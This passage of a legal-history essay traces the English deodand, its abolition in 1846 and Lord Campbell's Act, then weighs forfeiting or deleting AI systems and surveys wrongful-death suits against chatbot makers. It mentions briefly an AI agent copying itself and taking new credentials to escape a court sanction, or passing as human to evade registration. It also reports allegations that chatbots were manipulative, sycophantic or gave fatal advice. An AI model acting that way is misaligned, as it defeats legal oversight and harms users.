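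One complaint about deodands was that the money went to the wrong people. Campbell told the Lords in April 1846 that any penalty went to the Crown or the lord of the manor, and that relatives could get no compensation however negligent the owner had been (Hansard). He overstated this, since two London widows had received deodands in 1825. After a fatal accident on the Eastern Counties Railway in 1840, The Spectator reported that the lord of the manor planned to divide the deodand among three widows, but a juror in that case had heard that the company did not intend to pay anything. Campbell was right that the widows had no means of enforcing payment.

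He also thought an inquest jury was unfit to punish anyone, because the jurors had just been considering an untimely death, often where it happened, and were "in the inflamed state in which they must necessarily be". The Sonning and Harrow inquests do not support this view very well, since the jurors at both identified specific failures and suggested sensible precautions. They had much less guidance in choosing a sum of money, because the law gave them no scale for penalties.

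Another objection was that the proceeding was one-sided, because the company had not been charged with anything and so had no formal chance to defend itself. In practice, the big companies were well represented. At Sonning, Brunel gave evidence and questioned witnesses through the coroner. The objection would have had more force for a carter who could not afford a lawyer.

The hardest objection to answer concerned the amount. The Attorney General, Sir John Jervis, who had written a textbook on coroners, pointed out in August 1846 that a deodand depended on the value of the object and not the extent of the injury. The Lord Chancellor had given an extreme example the year before. If a cart overturned and threw a man under a passing hay wagon, both vehicles, their horses and the hay were forfeit. For the delivery van in the first section, the deodand would instead be too small, since the family's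 loss is ten times the van's value.

Wakley also complained that the rules failed to penalize the people at fault. A stable keeper who lent an unmanageable horse to a drunken apprentice might be more to blame for a death than the rider, but the law could not hold him responsible. A railway company could prove that it had inspected a carriage's wheels before the journey and still face a deodand if a wheel came off.

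These criticisms of the amount are hard to reconcile with Campbell's complaint about juries. The law as written ignored fault, and juries had been correcting that by sparing blameless owners and charging careless ones. An abolitionist could not easily object to both the defect and the correction, but he could argue that the correction was unlawful and did not work because the Queen's Bench kept quashing it.

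### The case for keeping or reforming it

The deodand's main defender in the Commons was James Stuart Wortley, a lawyer who admitted that the law was absurd. He argued on 11 August 1846 that the deodand was the only "cheap and ready compensation" available to the poor. An inquest took place within days, near the scene, and cost the family nothing. A lawsuit was slow and expensive, and Wortley feared that families would be left suing the railway servant who had caused the accident, who was usually "a man of straw". He wanted a select committee to consider the whole subject before Parliament abolished the deodand.

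The railway cases give his argument little support. The families at Sonning got nothing from the deodands, and a landowner claimed the Harrow money before the judges cancelled it. An inquest could be cheap and quick, but it yielded no money if the company later won in the Queen's Bench. Juries had more success when they bargained, as one apparently did with a shipowner in 1833. Cawthon and Smith also found juries using deodands to press for safety improvements, though Kirton-Darling says this was uncommon.

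Deterrence was a better argument for deodands, and even the abolitionists partly accepted it. Campbell conceded in 1845 that fear of a deodand might make coach proprietors and railway directors more careful. Lord Denman, the chief justice whose court had quashed many deodands, said in May 1846 that they were the only existing security against deaths caused by reckless conduct (Hansard). He still wanted to abolish them, and thought this made it more important to let families sue. Wakley, who had more experience of inquests than either man, told Campbell that the law did no good at all. His view may partly have reflected disappointment over Harrow. But companies expected to overturn deodands, so apart from the legal costs and bad publicity, the penalty was probably a weak deterrent.

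The obvious reform was to give the money to the bereaved. In 1841, the law magazine that had charted the rise of the deodand suggested letting inquest juries set aside part of the money for the dead person's family. Jervis himself told the Commons in July 1846 that it was "very desirable" for deodands to provide some compensation.

Three weeks later he opposed Wortley's motion, partly because lords of the manor would demand compensation for lost property if Parliament took their deodands and gave the money to victims. He said they would have no such claim if Parliament abolished deodands altogether. Campbell had similarly argued that a grant of deodands lasted only as long as deodands existed. Otherwise, he said, Parliament would have to compensate the executioner whenever it abolished a hanging offence, because the executioner was entitled to the dead man's clothes.

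Not all holders of these rights supported the bill. The borough of Liverpool, which reportedly made a considerable sum from deodands, petitioned against it (Hansard). One MP put the Crown's income from deodands at £700 or £800 a year, less than half of what the Harrow jury had tried to charge a single company. Jervis's reform would have left out the inquest. He distrusted the "defective machinery of a coroner's court" and wanted families to recover their money through an ordinary civil action, where a judge could restrain the jury.

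### Did the railways kill the deodand?

The railway companies may have had the deodand abolished because it had begun to cost them money. R. H. Wellington, who published a book on coroners in 1905, hinted at this when he remarked on the date of the Act. Cawthon describes lawyers, employers and judges working behind the scenes to influence Parliament, and Kirton-Darling largely accepts this account. The companies had powerful supporters. An MP calculated in August 1846 that Parliament had approved railway schemes needing £210 million in two sessions.

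In 1845 Campbell's bill dealt only with deodands, while a separate bill from Lord Lyttelton would have let families sue. Campbell said he would not abolish deodands, "objectionable as the system" was, unless Parliament also gave families the right to sue, because railway directors needed some reason to be careful. Neither bill became law that year, and in 1846 Campbell took charge of both.

He expected the railways to resist him, and in April he said that their influence would strengthen the opposition in the Commons, where a single company could muster eighty votes. By May he had heard that the Commons would reject both bills, so that deodands would continue and families would still get nothing. The expected opposition suggests that abolishing deodands was not the companies' main aim.

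The railway companies' resistance makes sense if they feared lawsuits more than deodands. By 1846 they could usually get a large deodand quashed, but they could not count on defeating a widow with a good claim. Families in Scotland could already sue, so the companies had some idea of the cost. The Lord Advocate, the chief law officer for Scotland, told the Commons that he had recently advised a railway to settle with a dead man's family by paying £1,000 to the children and a large sum to the widow. The total was more than the deodand the first Sonning jury had tried to impose for eight deaths.

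Campbell is the main source for this opposition, but he was trying to rally support. The Lord Chancellor suggested that somebody had invented the May rumour to tease Campbell. The Commons rejected Wortley's motion by 51 votes to six on 11 August, so the eighty railway votes never appeared. Some companies may have found the new lawsuits easier to accept because the deodand was being abolished, which would give them a smaller part in the outcome than the lobbying story suggests.

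The government also did not act quickly to help the companies after Sonning, their most famous defeat. In February 1842, two months later, the MP William Ewart asked whether ministers planned to change the law of deodand or to help the families of people killed on railways. The Attorney General replied that he knew of no such plan (Hansard).

The railways made the old law unworkable. They caused deaths that angered juries, owned machines valuable enough to justify large deodands, and could afford to challenge every one. But the Queen's Bench had removed most of the financial threat to the companies before Parliament replaced the deodand in 1846, and many of them probably liked the replacement less.

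Queen Victoria assented to the Deodands Act on 18 August 1846, and it took effect on 1 September. On 26 August she assented to the Act giving families a right to sue. Campbell had condemned inquest juries eighteen months earlier for trying to do much the same thing he now hoped juries would do under this second Act. He told the Lords on 21 August that if a railway company skimped on equipment or hired incompetent staff, juries could award the families enough to "read such companies a proper lesson" (Hansard).

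## Forfeiting or deleting an AI system that causes harm

Nobody seems to have proposed reviving the deodand by name for AI. But some writers want to let courts seize an AI agent, or the money it controls, when nobody can find its owner. American regulators have ordered several companies to delete models, and Argentina's government wants companies run by AI to pay for harm from their own assets. These measures act on a thing, as the deodand did, and they share some of its faults.

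### What a court would take

After a cart accident, a jury had to choose between the wheel, the cart and the load. With an AI agent, a court could choose between at least four things: the running copy (the program at work on one task and its record of that task); the model's weights; the surrounding software, which gives the model its instructions, tools and permissions; and the computers. These may have different owners. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents assembled from one company's base model, another's further training and a third's data.

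The choice of what to forfeit would decide the size of the penalty. In the deleted-records case, the running copy probably stopped when it finished tidying, and it is worth nothing. The weights might have cost the developer £100 million to train. The computers may belong to a data-centre firm that did not know what was running on them. A court that wanted to spare the developer could name the running copy, much as the jury at Boston named the rocks and spared the ship.

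AI systems can be copied, which creates a difficulty that deodand juries never faced. When a horse kicked a man to death, its owner had little reason to suspect his other horses, but copies of a model share its faults. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, asked whether the law should treat one running copy as the wrongdoer or all copies together. Taking one copy would leave the same fault in thousands of others, while taking them all would deprive thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the accident of a working product.

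It may also be hard to identify which copy of an AI system caused the harm. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that a single conversation can move between data centres mid-sentence, and that dozens of copies may work on one task. Their longer paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), describes a hypothetical case involving agents built on different companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service whose operator says its AIs only pass on what users provide. Some of these agents might count as 18 separate wrongdoers, or as part of a single one.

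### Claims against ships and seized property

Maritime law still allows claims against a thing. Someone with a claim over a collision or an unpaid bill can ask a court to arrest the ship, and officers then detain it in port. The owner can usually free it by appearing in court and giving security for the claim. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues explain that the procedure arose because ships could do great harm while their owners were far away and hard to sue.

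Unlike the money from a deodand, the money from an arrested ship goes to the claimant. The claimant must still have a valid claim, which after a collision normally means proving bad navigation. Arresting the ship therefore solves the problem of a missing owner but doesn't make fault easier to prove.

Courts treat other property in the same way. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the casks were nominally the defendant. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that such cases let a court decide who is entitled to the property, without making the property legally responsible for anything. The decision binds everyone with an interest in the property, including people the court cannot find. They note in a footnote that these actions may have originated in the deodand. Recent writing on AI rarely invokes the deodand more directly than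 this.

American civil forfeiture is closer to the deodand, because the government keeps what it takes. The government can bring a case against property connected with a crime without convicting the owner. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a leased yacht on which police had found marijuana. The leasing company had not known about the marijuana, so it was in the same position as Blackstone's neighbour who lent out his sword. The Court traced the practice to the deodand. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal forfeiture cases.

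Leibo and colleagues would adapt the ship procedure for AI. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, a court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its core software. They considered requiring every agent to have a human sponsor instead, but a sponsor can die, hide behind shell companies, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

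The comparison with a ship fits the agent's money but not its software, because a ship is a single valuable object that eventually has to call at a port. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens the same business under another name. They propose requiring agents to register before they can do business. A court could then revoke the registration, which is harder to copy than software because somebody else has to issue it.

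### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies destroy models. The law firm Mintz (2024) dates the practice to a 2019 settlement that required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data it had harvested from Facebook users. In January 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete, within ninety days, models built on unlawfully obtained user data.

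The FTC required companies to delete the models as well as the data because a model's behaviour comes from its training data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a company that deleted only the photographs would keep most of what it had gained from them. The orders are therefore more like taking a thief's profits than taking a cart that ran somebody over. The FTC objected to how the companies had obtained the data, and it did not need to show that the models had hurt anyone. This reasoning would not cover a model that was trained on lawfully obtained data but deleted a supplier's records.

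The FTC has recently become less keen on deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that deletion was common in privacy settlements under former chair Lina Khan. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people saw deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. A settlement the same day with the dating site OkCupid, which had passed users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, required neither payment nor deletion. In December 2025, the FTC had also set aside an order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

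The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company deleted both the photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. Some Democrats had complained that the OkCupid settlement was too weak, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), and Clarifai reported the deletion to one of them, Representative Lori Trahan. Political pressure may have mattered more here than the FTC's legal powers.

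Product recalls deal with dangerous behaviour more directly than forfeiture does. In 2023 the self-driving car company Cruise recalled its whole fleet of 950 cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise carried out the recall by updating the software, and it kept the cars. A recall also suits software better because it covers every copy with the fault and ends once the maker has corrected it. It does not compensate the injured person, who needs a separate claim.

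### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) points out that this status would help a victim only if the robot owned assets or carried insurance.

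The Commission did not take up the idea. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) reports that the Commission's expert group concluded in 2019 that electronic personhood was unnecessary, because harm by even fully autonomous systems could be traced to existing people or organisations. The Parliament changed its position in October 2020, stating that AI systems had no legal personality. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. The Idaho law's sponsor, quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, said one of its purposes was to protect "individual accountability".

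In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for companies that AI agents could run without human shareholders. Compensation for harm caused by the agents would come from the company's assets. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous kind of company would still need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The bill had not become law by late September, and experts were warning of a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

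Arbel, Goldstein and Salib like the rule about assets but think victims could not use it under the bill. A company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name, but a victim could not tell which company's agent had done the damage. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and the government would give the company a secure digital key that links its agents and assets to it.

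The economist Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that personhood is the useful part of such schemes. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that when corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, they have always had human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Personhood alone would not give an agent a representative or assets, or give anyone a way to stop it. She would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, which require an identifiable person to register the machine and show that there is money to cover damage, and which let officials suspend its use.

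The A-corp and Rajagopalan's scheme both depend on a register and on assets that a court can reach. The amount of those assets matters at least as much as whose name they are in.

### Why the value of the thing is the wrong penalty

Suppose the owner of the delivery van can spend £100 on a precaution, such as an extra sensor, that halves the chance of a death from 0.001 to 0.0005. The precaution is worth 0.0005 times what a death would cost the owner.

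If the owner must pay the family's full loss of £600,000, the precaution is worth 0.0005 × £600,000, or £300, to the owner, so a sensible owner spends the £100. If the owner only forfeits the £60,000 van, the precaution is worth 0.0005 × £60,000, or £30, and the owner saves money by skipping it, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same.

Forfeiture would make the precaution worthwhile for the owner only if the van were worth at least £200,000. Blackstone's rule for moving carts required taking the parcels as well, but that would help only if they were worth at least £140,000. Forfeiture also gives owners a reason to use cheap equipment. If the owner replaces the van with an old one worth £20,000, the precaution is worth only £10 to them, although an old van may well be more dangerous.

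Owners have other reasons to be careful, such as bad publicity and the criminal law, but those exist whichever rule applies. Combining forfeiture with damages does not help much either. The owner would then lose £660,000 and value the precaution at £330, so the only extra precautions the owner would take are those costing between £300 and £330, which is more than they save the family.

Forfeiting the van may also penalize the wrong party. The delivery firm that owns it can fit a sensor, but only the developer can retrain the driving model, and the developer would lose nothing if the Crown took the van. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to remedy it. Forfeiture assigns liability to the object's owner, who may meet neither criterion.

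When the thing is expensive and the harm is small, forfeiture gives the owner too much incentive to prevent the harm. In the deleted-records case, a modern forfeiture law might apply even though nobody died. Suppose the developer could make the agent ask before deleting anything, which would cut the chance of the £400,000 loss by 0.001. The change would save £400 on average, but it would be worth £100,000, or 250 times as much, to a developer who stood to lose weights worth £100 million.

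A developer might respond by withdrawing the coding agent, refusing to let it touch files, or transferring the weights to another company and renting them back. Courts would be under pressure to find excuses for leniency, as juries did with ships and the Queen's Bench did with railway engines. The law might therefore seem severe but usually cost the developer nothing.

Some newer proposals avoid this problem by separating the penalty from the price of the machine. Leibo and colleagues describe a "digital peculium", named after the separate fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave for doing business. The Roman fund also capped the owner's liability. Under their proposal, an agent's owner would put money in a locked account, or buy insurance, to cover damage. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar scheme using cryptocurrency, in which human sponsors would bear the liability at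 first and insurance and deposits would gradually take over.

Whether this works depends on the size of the deposit. If the van's owner deposits £60,000 and owes nothing beyond that, the precaution is worth £30 to the owner, as under forfeiture. If the deposit is £600,000, the precaution is worth £300. The same limit applies to any small delivery firm whose only asset is a van, whether or not AI runs it, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. A victim of such a firm gains little from a right to full damages unless someone has made the firm buy insurance.

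### Stopping an agent

Asaro says human control of a machine has served as both a "kill switch", because a person could stop the machine, and a "policy lever", because the law could make that person more careful. Forfeiture is a poor policy lever for the reasons above, but it looks better as a kill switch because an impounded van cannot run anyone over.

A court can stop a machine without confiscating it. If a van's driving software is at fault, suspending every van that uses it protects more people than confiscating one, and the owners can use their vans again once the developer has fixed the problem. Deleting the software too soon could do harm, because investigators may need its records to find out what happened, and they cannot test a deleted model to see whether it would make the same mistake again.

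Forfeiture is also attractive because nobody has to prove carelessness. That would help the supplier whose records disappeared, but the supplier would still have to prove which agent deleted the files, and the Crown would receive the forfeited property while the supplier's £400,000 remained lost. Under the older custom of noxal surrender, the supplier would receive the agent itself, which is a copy of a coding tool it could probably rent by the month. Strict liability would also spare the supplier from proving carelessness, and the payment would match the loss.

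Some writers hope that the threat of seizure would influence the agent itself. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that the law can deter an AI that owns property, as it can a person or a company, but not an AI with nothing to lose. In an A-corp, the agent holding the digital key would have a reason to supervise any other agents it took on, because the company could lose its money and computing resources through their mistakes.

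Using the threat of seizure to deter AI agents assumes that they generally act to protect their resources and consider the risk of a court order when they do. Most agents today work on a user's account and lose nothing when the task ends. Seizing one copy's assets also doesn't change how other copies behave unless somebody retrains them or tells them about it. Deterrence might work on agents that run for years and manage their own money, but it is a weak reason to seize ordinary ones.

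People may want to see an AI system punished. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* mentions earlier research in which the public wanted to hold AI liable while recognising that it did not meet the usual conditions for punishment. Holmes described a similar impulse in his account of the deodand. This impulse may explain the appeal of proposals to forfeit or delete AI systems, but satisfying it gives the injured person no money.

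### When nobody can find the owner

Seizure could be most useful against the untraceable agent. A court could try to take the weights, the rented computers or the stolen £2 million.

The weights are the least useful thing to forfeit or delete. Anyone can download them free, so a jury would have to value the operator's copy at nothing. Deleting that copy would stop this agent only if neither the operator nor the agent had already made another. The checks that Leibo and colleagues want from model providers, such as refusing to serve an agent without valid credentials, would not help with a downloaded copy either.

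The computers are worth something, but they belong to the company that rented them out. Forfeiting them would repeat the injustice of the borrowed sword, unless the company had ignored signs of fraud. It would usually be enough for the company to shut down the agent and preserve a copy for the police. The company could then rent the computers to somebody else.

The money is the best target, and English courts can already pursue it without treating the agent as a person. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid a Bitcoin ransom to hackers it could not identify, and investigators traced some of the coins to an account at an exchange. The High Court held that the coins were property and froze them. Victims of the untraceable agent could ask for a similar order against any account or cryptocurrency wallet that held their money. They would then be recovering their own property rather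 than relying on the Crown's discretion.

The victims would have to move quickly, since an agent can transfer money through many accounts in minutes. A compulsory deposit would not help them, because a thief would not pay it. Registration might do more if banks refused to deal with unregistered agents, but an agent that can pass for a human customer would evade the check. Once the £2 million has gone, nothing worth seizing is left, and the victims need a person or a firm to sue.

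## The family's claim for a death after 1846

The first clause of the UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, known as Lord Campbell's Act, gave families a claim for a death caused by a "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default", but only if the dead person could have sued had he or she survived. Whoever would have owed damages to that person owed them to the family instead.

If the Act had been in force when Elizabeth Andrews died at Nine Elms in 1840, a court would have had to ask whether she could have sued the South-Western Railway for her injuries had she lived. Her close relatives would have had a claim if she could have sued, but not otherwise.

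Under the same test, the company could raise the same defences against the family as it could have raised against the victim. At the time, people whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident usually recovered nothing for their injuries, so the family of a man who walked carelessly in front of a train got nothing either. The clause also let a family sue even if the killing was a felony.

Under the second clause, the dead person's wife, husband, parents and children could benefit from the claim. The executor or administrator, who handled the estate, had to bring the action for them. The jury awarded damages in proportion to what each had lost by the death, and decided how to divide the money.

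The Act's other clauses allowed one action for each death, brought within twelve months, and entitled the defendant to full particulars of the claim. Companies could be sued as well as individuals. "Parent" included grandparents and step-parents, and "child" included grandchildren and stepchildren. The Act took effect at once and did not apply to Scotland.

The 1846 Act allowed a claim for a death where the old rule in *Baker v Bolton* had barred one. It did not make anyone liable for a kind of conduct that had been lawful before. According to Hansard, the Lord Advocate told the Commons on 22 July 1846 that he did not understand the bill "to establish a new ground of liability".

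### Objections in the Commons

Hansard records that a Commons committee approved an earlier version of the bill in July 1845 with none of the government's lawyers present. When the lawyers examined the bill a year later, they found a good deal wrong with it.

Sir Frederic Thesiger, a former Attorney General, would have preferred to let the executor sue as the dead person could have done, with the damages joining the rest of the estate. Jervis, the Attorney General, replied that a dead man's creditors would be paid first, so a colliery owner might settle a miner's debts while the widow got nothing. The Act as passed avoided this by giving the damages directly to the relatives.

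Jervis objected that if one railway accident killed an artisan living on weekly wages and a man with £10,000 a year for life, the bill would make the company owe the two families very different sums for the same act. Nobody in the debate answered him, though an obvious answer was that the law already treated injured survivors this way, since a rich man who could no longer work lost more than a poor one. The Act did have the effect Jervis described, and the railway companies were still complaining about it seventeen years later.

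Sir James Graham, a former Home Secretary, was thinking of the northern coalfields, where a single explosion had sometimes killed about ninety people. He said the cause was nearly always neglect by some ignorant and badly paid worker. If the owners were liable for that neglect, he argued, they might face eighty or ninety lawsuits, some from distant next of kin who had lost nothing. The Lord Advocate suggested naming the relatives who could sue, and the Act did so. This excluded distant relatives, but owners could still face a separate lawsuit for each death.

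Viscount Sandon worried that a widow might remarry and that the children's money might go "in a drunken frolic" the day after the verdict. To address this, the Lord Advocate proposed letting the jury divide the damages. The original bill would have given the money to the next of kin. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords in August that the Commons had changed this to a division among the family.

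A drafting problem could also have defeated the bill's purpose. Thesiger and Graham pointed out that the bill put liability on the person who had "caused" the death, which might mean the signalman and not the company. The final text instead puts it on the person who would have been liable if the victim had lived. A railway company that would have had to pay a passenger injured by its signalman's mistake therefore had to pay the family if the passenger died.

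### Only loss measurable in money

The Act required juries to compensate the family for the injury that the death had caused them, but did not specify whether grief counted as an injury. In *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852), the Queen's Bench decided that it did not, and ordered a new trial of a widow's claim because the jury might have included damages for her distress. The judges pointed out that Parliament had called the statute an Act for compensating families, and that a jury could hardly measure how much each relative had suffered.

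*Franklin v South Eastern Railway* (1858) settled that a reasonable expectation of financial benefit was enough for a claim. An ageing father had lost a grown son who used to help him with work worth 3s. 6d. a week, though the son had no legal duty to do so. The father could claim, but only for the value of the help he could have expected.

Many deaths therefore cost the wrongdoer little or nothing. A young child earned nothing, and the death of an old person with no dependants caused nobody a financial loss. Relatives outside the list could not claim even if the death ruined them, so a niece who lived entirely on her uncle's income got nothing. An unmarried partner could not claim either, and the courts also excluded illegitimate children.

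Other families had a claim but could not use it because, as Kirton-Darling points out, they had to take formal steps to administer the dead person's estate before suing, which was impractical for the very poor. Claims over railway passengers increased, but workers' families did badly, partly because judges treated workers as having accepted the risks of the job. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that "all interests are arrayed against the survivors", however gross the neglect. Campbell had hoped juries would use damages to punish railway companies, but judges warned them not to.

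The pecuniary rule could give a wealthy family a large claim even when its property was intact. In April 1860 a Hertfordshire landowner with almost £4,000 a year died at Hatfield when a rail snapped. The rail was old and cracked at both ends, and the company had turned it over and put it back. He left a wife, nine children and no will, so the eldest son inherited most of the property. The widow had £1,000 a year and the eight younger children £100 each. The younger children had lost the money their father would have spent from his income on bringing them up, and the courts accepted this as a financial loss.

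### The railway companies' bill of 1863

The Hatfield case led the railway companies to complain openly, and in May 1863 Sir James Fergusson introduced a bill on their behalf. According to Hansard, his Accidents Compensation Bill would have capped compensation at £400 for a first-class passenger, £300 for second class and £200 for third. Passengers who valued their lives above these limits could have bought extra cover from the railway company.

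Fergusson's main argument was one Jervis had made before. A subaltern and a gentleman with £10,000 a year paid the same fare, and the company learned only after a fatal accident how much its liability for them differed. Carriers of goods were better protected, since a company did not owe the full value of a racehorse killed on a train unless the owner had declared that value beforehand.

He also complained of fraud and of juries swayed by prejudice. One man had made so much money from claims that his friends in Shrewsbury called his new house "Compensation Hall". After an accident on the Whitehaven Junction Railway in 1861 that broke no bones and damaged no carriage, thirty of the thirty-four passengers claimed, and the company paid £9,436 plus £741 in costs. These stories are about survivors, so they are poor evidence against the 1846 Act, which dealt only with deaths.

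Under the bill, relatives who had depended on the dead person to any extent could have claimed, which might have helped the niece. But the caps were low, and families would still have had to prove that the company was at fault.

The government opposed it for that reason. Its spokesman said that a carrier of goods was absolutely responsible for the goods' safety, whereas a railway was liable for harm to passengers only if it had been negligent. A passenger who bought the extra cover would be paying the company to insure him against its own wrongdoing. Another MP compared the caps to the tariffs of King Athelstan's day, which set the payment for killing a peasant at £13.

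A director of the North Eastern Railway said the company had killed only about one passenger in 14 million. An opponent replied that it could then easily afford the damages. The Commons rejected the bill by 90 votes to 70, which was closer than the mockery in the debate would suggest.

### The settlement for David Jobson

Most families settled out of court, and the letters about one such settlement survive. On 28 December 1879 the Tay Bridge collapsed under a train, killing everyone on board. *The Tay Bridge disaster and the major personal injury claim* (Shiels, 2015) follows the largest claim, for the death of David Jobson, a 41-year-old merchant from Dundee who left a wife and five children. The accident was in Scotland, so the claim arose under Scottish law and not the 1846 Act, but the two sides argued much as an English family and company would have.

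The widow's solicitor, David Duncan, first asked for £20,000, then £14,000, then £10,000. By 1 July 1880 he was willing to recommend £8,000. The North British Railway's solicitor, Thomas Thornton, thought he could settle for less and asked for authority to offer up to about £7,500.

The company secretary, G. B. Nieland, was alarmed and wanted to know what Jobson had actually earned. He asked for the rent of Jobson's house and business premises, the number of his servants, his chief assistant's salary and six years of income-tax returns. The returns showed an income of £400 a year. Nieland then proposed £3,500, which would bring in £175 a year at 5 per cent and leave the capital untouched.

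Applying his 5 per cent to the other figures shows what each would have meant to the family.

| Figure | Stage | Yearly income at 5% | Share of Jobson's £400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | First claim | £1,000 | 250% |
| £8,000 | Duncan, July 1880 | £400 | 100% |
| £3,500 | Nieland, August 1880 | £175 | 44% |
| £6,000 | Duncan, autumn 1880 | £300 | 75% |
| £4,500 | Thornton, autumn 1880 | £225 | 56% |
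| £5,400 | Agreed, December 1880 | £270 | 68% |

The £8,000 would have replaced Jobson's whole income, although he must have spent some of it on himself. The final £5,400 was about two-thirds of that sum, close to the share that English courts later adopted for a widow. This may be a coincidence, since Shiels finds no sign that the two sides applied a settled legal principle, and the agreement did not divide the money between the widow and the children. Scottish law also allowed compensation for grief, and nobody recorded whether the £5,400 included any.

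The tax return gave the company its best argument, but the directors also wanted to avoid a lawsuit. They needed public support for a new bridge, and fighting widows in court would not have helped. The directors told Thornton to settle at £5,000, which Nieland called "quite enough", and then paid £400 more plus Duncan's costs. If the 1863 caps had applied, Jobson's family would have been entitled to £300, or £15 a year, because he was probably travelling second class.

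The company settled every Tay Bridge claim without litigation. It also asked a public relief fund to return the company's £500 donation. The fund had spent less than £2,000 of the £6,527 it had collected. Shiels suggests that the differences between rich and poor families' settlements deserve more attention.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

American states passed their own wrongful-death laws, many modelled on Lord Campbell's Act, and families are now using them against AI companies. The suits so far concern chatbots, which mostly talk to people, rather than agents, which act for them. They still show what a bereaved family has to establish after an AI system has played some part in a death.

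The first prominent case was *Garcia v Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that let users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that those conversations had led to his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

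In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the company had caused the death. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also rejected an argument that chatbot companies are protected by Section 230, the American law that shields websites from claims over what their users post.

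*Raine v. OpenAI* followed in August 2025. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but let them continue (Fortune, 2025). The complaint has seven counts. Two allege a defective product under strict liability, two allege negligence and one relies on California's unfair-competition law. The last two are the parents' own claim for wrongful death and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate. The parents need to prove one of the earlier counts or a similar wrong, because a death alone doesn't make OpenAI liable, just as it didn't make a railway liable in 1846.

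OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, and his parents' lawyer attacked that argument in the Claims Journal (2025) version of the story. Under the 1846 Act, anything that would have defeated Adam's own claim would also have defeated his parents' claim.

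Later suits allege several wrongs. Seven filed in November 2025, four of them over suicides, claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please, according to Fortune (2025). Others allege bad advice. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, say ChatGPT recommended a fatal combination of drugs. Another couple blame ChatGPT for a schedule that took their epileptic daughter off the medicine keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

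Some wrongful-death claims concern people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Her estate's suit was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to name Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Adams had not agreed to any terms of use, so OpenAI cannot argue that she broke them. But her estate has to connect the company to a killing committed by her son.

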